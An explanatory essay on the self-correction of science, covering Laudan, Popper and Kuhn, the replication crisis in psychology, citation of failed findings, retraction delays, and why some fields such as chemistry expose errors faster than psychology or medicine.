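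In *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, the philosopher Larry Laudan objected that theories don't correct themselves the way estimates of proportions do. A new estimate of a proportion automatically replaces the old one, but an experiment that refutes a theory doesn't supply a better one. Ruling out a theory brings scientists closer to the true one only if the true one is among those they are considering, and they rarely have a complete list of the possibilities. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan added that even successful theories can be badly wrong. The theory that heat is a fluid made good predictions, but no such fluid exists.

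Mayo defends a more modest version of Peirce's claim. Scientists can design tests that would very probably expose a particular error if it were there, and they can also test their own methods, for instance by shaking the sack and drawing another sample. This is enough to detect errors, but Laudan's objection is more serious when it comes to correcting them, because people seldom give up a theory until they have a replacement.

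### Popper's case for small mistakes

Karl Popper agreed that no method guarantees the truth, and he thought science progresses by removing errors one at a time. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He therefore argued that scientists should propose theories that could fail, try hard to make them fail, and replace those that do.

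In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued similarly for small social reforms. If a city raises its bus fares and loses passengers, officials know what to reverse. If it changes the fares, routes, parking rules and school day all at once, nobody can tell which change caused the loss. Officials who have staked their careers on a grand plan also have a reason to silence complaints about it. Lindblom also argued for small policy steps, but Popper's argument depends more on people being able to see a failure and being free to point it out.

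A failed prediction seldom refutes a theory as clearly as a black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, because the error may be in the instrument or the arithmetic. Popper accepted this, and later wrote that scientists need some dogmatism, because those who give up a theory too quickly never learn how much it can explain.

### Kuhn and the red six of spades

Thomas Kuhn gave dogmatism a much larger role in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most scientists, he argued, do "normal science", in which they take the basic theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. When a result doesn't fit the theory, they assume that someone has made a mistake or will explain it later. If these *anomalies* pile up or become too troublesome, the field enters a crisis, and scientists may switch to a rival theory.

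In Kuhn's account, science corrects itself late and in large steps. But a crisis usually grows out of many failures, so his account supports the view that correction comes late more than the view that it requires a single shock.

Kuhn illustrated resistance to anomalies with an experiment from *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), in which Bruner and Postman showed playing cards to 28 students. The first exposure lasted 10 milliseconds, and they lengthened it until the student identified the card twice in a row. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts.

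Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but they still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards at one second. All but one student at some point mistook a trick card for a normal one, for instance by calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Others saw purple or "black in red light", and one became so confused that they were no longer sure what a spade looked like.

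Students recognised trick cards faster once they had seen one. Those who had seen no cards at all needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card, compared with 230 after seeing one trick card and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards didn't help, so the students had probably learned what kind of error to expect, though Bruner and Postman could not fully separate this from practice. Some students also sensed that something was wrong before they could say what, so recognition that looked sudden may have developed gradually.

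The experiment is a weak model of science, because scientists can usually re-examine their evidence. It is also uncertain whether the students were resisting anything. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, a page in an online register of replications, lists one re-examination, by Horner and Tung (2011), records its outcome as mixed, and quotes their conclusion that the findings were inconsistent with resistance. Normal decks have no red spades, and a spade looks rather like an upside-down heart, so someone who glimpses a red blur of that shape is right to guess hearts.

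### When to set an anomaly aside

Scientists can reason in the same way about a strange result. For about 60 years, the Moon's closest point to the Earth moved twice as fast as Newton's theory seemed to predict. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and around 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics. In 1859 astronomers learned that Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, and some looked for an undiscovered planet that might be disturbing it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein explained the orbit with a new one in 1915. Astronomers couldn't easily have known in advance which of the two anomalies was a fault in the theory.

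Suppose one anomaly in 100 reveals a real fault in the theory and the other 99 are mistakes. Suppose also that an independent laboratory reproduces a real anomaly 80% of the time and a mistaken one 5% of the time. Each successful reproduction then makes the odds that the anomaly is real 16 times higher.

| Laboratories that have reproduced the anomaly | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
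| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 98% |

A scientist who is unmoved by the first report of a result that contradicts a theory, but abandons the theory after the third replication, is weighing the evidence correctly. An outsider would see a long period of indifference and then a sudden conversion, which is roughly what Kuhn described.

Gradual correction works only if someone repeats the experiment and adds each result to the earlier ones, as in a cumulative sum. If people instead take each recurrence of an anomaly as a sign that it is harmless, as in the normalization of deviance, they become more confident when they should be more worried. The laboratories that repeat the experiment must also be independent, because two that use the same contaminated chemical can reproduce the same mistake.

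### Psychology before and after 2011

Psychology's *replication crisis* is a good test of these accounts because it is recent and well documented. In the crisis, researchers repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the original result.

Some psychologists had known for decades that their field hardly ever checked its findings. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* describes a review of 362 psychology articles that found no replications, and another of 1,046 clinical and counselling papers from 1967 to 1970 that found 1% were replications. Surveys of editors and reviewers found that many preferred new findings. By contrast, in three issues of a leading social psychology journal in 1993, 33 of 42 papers replicated something, either directly or "conceptually" (by testing the same idea in a different way). But a failed conceptual replication is weak evidence against the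 original finding, since the researcher can blame the difference in method.

Three events in 2011 made the problem hard to ignore. The psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal and claimed they showed people sensing future events. Investigators found that Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, had invented data. And Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how easily ordinary flexibility in analysing data produces false results. At the usual threshold, a researcher who tests for an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of finding one. Someone who tries five independent analyses and reports the best has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5).

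Bem's paper was a shock because it used methods that other psychologists accepted, so they had to believe in precognition or doubt the methods. Methodologists had criticised those methods years earlier, but most of the reform came after the shock, as with the bridges that engineers had already listed as unsafe. Because three events happened in one year and reformers were already at work, it is hard to say how much any one event contributed.

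In the largest check, published in 2015 as *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, researchers repeated 100 studies from three journals. The effects they found were about half the original size on average, and slightly over 60% of the originally significant results failed to replicate. Some of these failures were themselves mistaken. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several in which the original researchers found something wrong with the replication's data and wrote a response. The replicators have been slow to correct these mistakes, and the project's records still don't mark those replications as invalid or inconclusive.

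A growing number of journals now require researchers to state their hypotheses in advance, use large enough samples and publish their data and code, according to Paul von Hippel's essay *When Does Science Self-Correct?*. Some offer *registered reports*, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone collects the data, so exciting results can't sway them. The format spread gradually, from a handful of journals around 2013 to more than 300 within a decade. It seems to make a difference, since Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers in their sample supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

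The reforms therefore began after a shock and then spread gradually, but they mostly apply to new research and do little about errors already in print. *Correction notices in psychology* estimates that journals publish about one correction for every 100 psychology articles. It also cites a check of 35 articles with open data, in which 24 contained at least one number that the checkers could not reproduce. Thirteen still did after the original researchers helped.

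### Citing findings that failed

If scientists correct old errors, they should rely less on a finding after it fails to replicate. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in the 2015 project. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it.

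*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers from psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure. This is higher than von Hippel's 3% partly because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted any mention of contrary evidence and looked only at findings that had failed.

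The gap may not be general. It was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and in psychology alone it was small and not statistically significant. Experts who bet on the outcomes before the replications predicted them well, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals' reviewers can also spot a result that is unlikely to replicate but apply lower standards when it is interesting. They can't test this with their data. The experts placed their bets after the crisis had begun, so they may have been more suspicious than the reviewers who had accepted the papers years before.

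The most favourable evidence for gradual correction comes from *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023). It compared citations of 228 papers before and after a failed replication, allowing for the usual rise and fall as a paper ages. A failed replication was associated with a 14% drop, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and the effect grew with time. This doesn't contradict von Hippel's result, since his study of 98 articles could easily have missed a drop of that size. Other criticism of the same papers may have caused some of the decline. But some of the remaining citations are critical, so favourable ones probably fell by more than 14%.

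Psychologists seem to correct old findings gradually but very slowly, since a paper that fails to replicate still keeps six-sevenths of its citations and remains influential.

One defence is that most errors don't need correcting. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, and an error that nobody uses does little harm. The paper simulates a field in which researchers mainly replicate findings in the top tenth by citations. Checking 100 popular findings out of 1,000 takes a tenth of the work of checking them all. This is a sensible way to choose which findings to check, but it saves effort only if people then stop relying on the ones that fail.

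Psychologists may also drop an idea without refuting it. *Psychology, replication & beyond* compares disputes in the field to trench warfare and argues that researchers often abandon a theory because they lose interest. The error then stops misleading new research but may remain in textbooks.

### How long a retraction takes

A journal retracts a paper when errors or misconduct are so serious that nobody should rely on it. Retraction is the most formal kind of correction in science, and its delay can be measured because publication and retraction are both dated. Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, examined 25,480 retracted articles from 1923 to 2023 and found an average delay of 1,045 days, or nearly three years. The longest was 81 years.

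Publishers differ widely in how quickly they retract papers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found median delays from 41 days at the engineering publisher IEEE to 1,568 days at PLoS, which publishes mainly in biology and medicine. A short delay isn't necessarily a good sign, because a publisher that never re-examines its old papers will retract only recent ones.

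Retraction delays may have become shorter. Palmer's *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* reports research in which the average delay fell from about 50 months before 2002 to 24 months in the decade afterwards. But the researchers warned that some recent papers might still need retracting. A study that ends in 2012, for example, would miss the retraction of a 2010 paper ten years after publication.

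PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, helps show how long journals take to correct errors after readers detect them. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* reports that 20,784 papers had comments there before their retraction, about a third of all papers retracted since the site opened in 2012. The median time between the first comment and the retraction was 10 months, so some reader had probably noticed a problem well before the journal acted. The true delay after detection is longer, since the figure leaves out papers that readers have rightly criticised and journals have never retracted.

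Some retractions cluster, as they would if errors were caught only after shocks. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society with a catalogue going back to 1997, retracted nothing until 2020, and 98% of its 354 retractions since then concern one incident. Oppenlaender notes that the society calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". However, a batch of papers with the same fault is closer to one error than to several hundred.

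Even a retraction doesn't remove an error from use. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) checked a random sample of retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had only one such citation, and a single paper accounted for over a quarter of the total. The same study searched a large collection of papers used to train language models and found about a third of the retracted papers it looked for. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Researchers can look up whether a paper has been retracted, but a model trained on that collection would have learned those papers without the warning.

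### Why some fields are faster

Von Hippel contrasts psychology with two episodes in the natural sciences. In 1900, the eminent chemist Wilhelm Ostwald announced that he had made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. Carl Bosch, a junior chemist there, couldn't make it work. He eventually found that the nitrogen had come from a contaminant in the iron Ostwald used as a catalyst. Ostwald dismissed him as an inexperienced know-nothing, but BASF turned the process down. In 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Within six months, other laboratories reported that they had failed to reproduce it.

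In both cases, other people needed the result to be true. BASF wanted to make ammonia with Ostwald's process, so finding his mistake saved it a great deal of money. A psychologist who finds that a famous effect is false has much less to gain, particularly if journal editors don't want replications. Results that more people depend on also get more checks. If three laboratories a year build on a false result and each has an even chance of discovering the fault, the error has a one in eight chance of going unnoticed that year. If only one laboratory builds on it every ten years, the error has an even chance of going unnoticed for a decade.

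A later episode suggests that dependence matters even within chemistry. After the First World War, Fritz Haber, who had succeeded with ammonia where Ostwald failed, tried to extract gold from seawater to pay Germany's reparations. His backers relied on an estimate from 1878. When Haber went to sea in 1923, he found less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he expected. The estimate had misled people for 45 years before Haber, who needed the gold, found that it was wrong.

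Chemists can also specify the conditions under which a reaction should work. If another chemist uses the same temperature, pressure and catalyst and gets nothing, one of them has made a mistake. When a teaching method succeeds in one school and fails in another, its supporters can blame the teachers, the pupils or the neighbourhood, and they may be right.

Von Hippel's evidence is a few stories about famous errors, which are the errors people are most likely to check. He reports that his friends in the natural sciences also know of results that don't replicate, typically in areas where only one laboratory has the equipment and few others care. A reader of his essay objected that medicine has been slow to correct itself even though it is a natural science with obvious practical uses.

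Medicine shows why usefulness isn't enough to expose errors. BASF's chemists could see a failure by looking in the flask. But a doctor who prescribes a worthless drug will see many patients recover anyway, and can't tell from any one of them what would have happened without it. The failure becomes visible only when someone compares large groups of patients.
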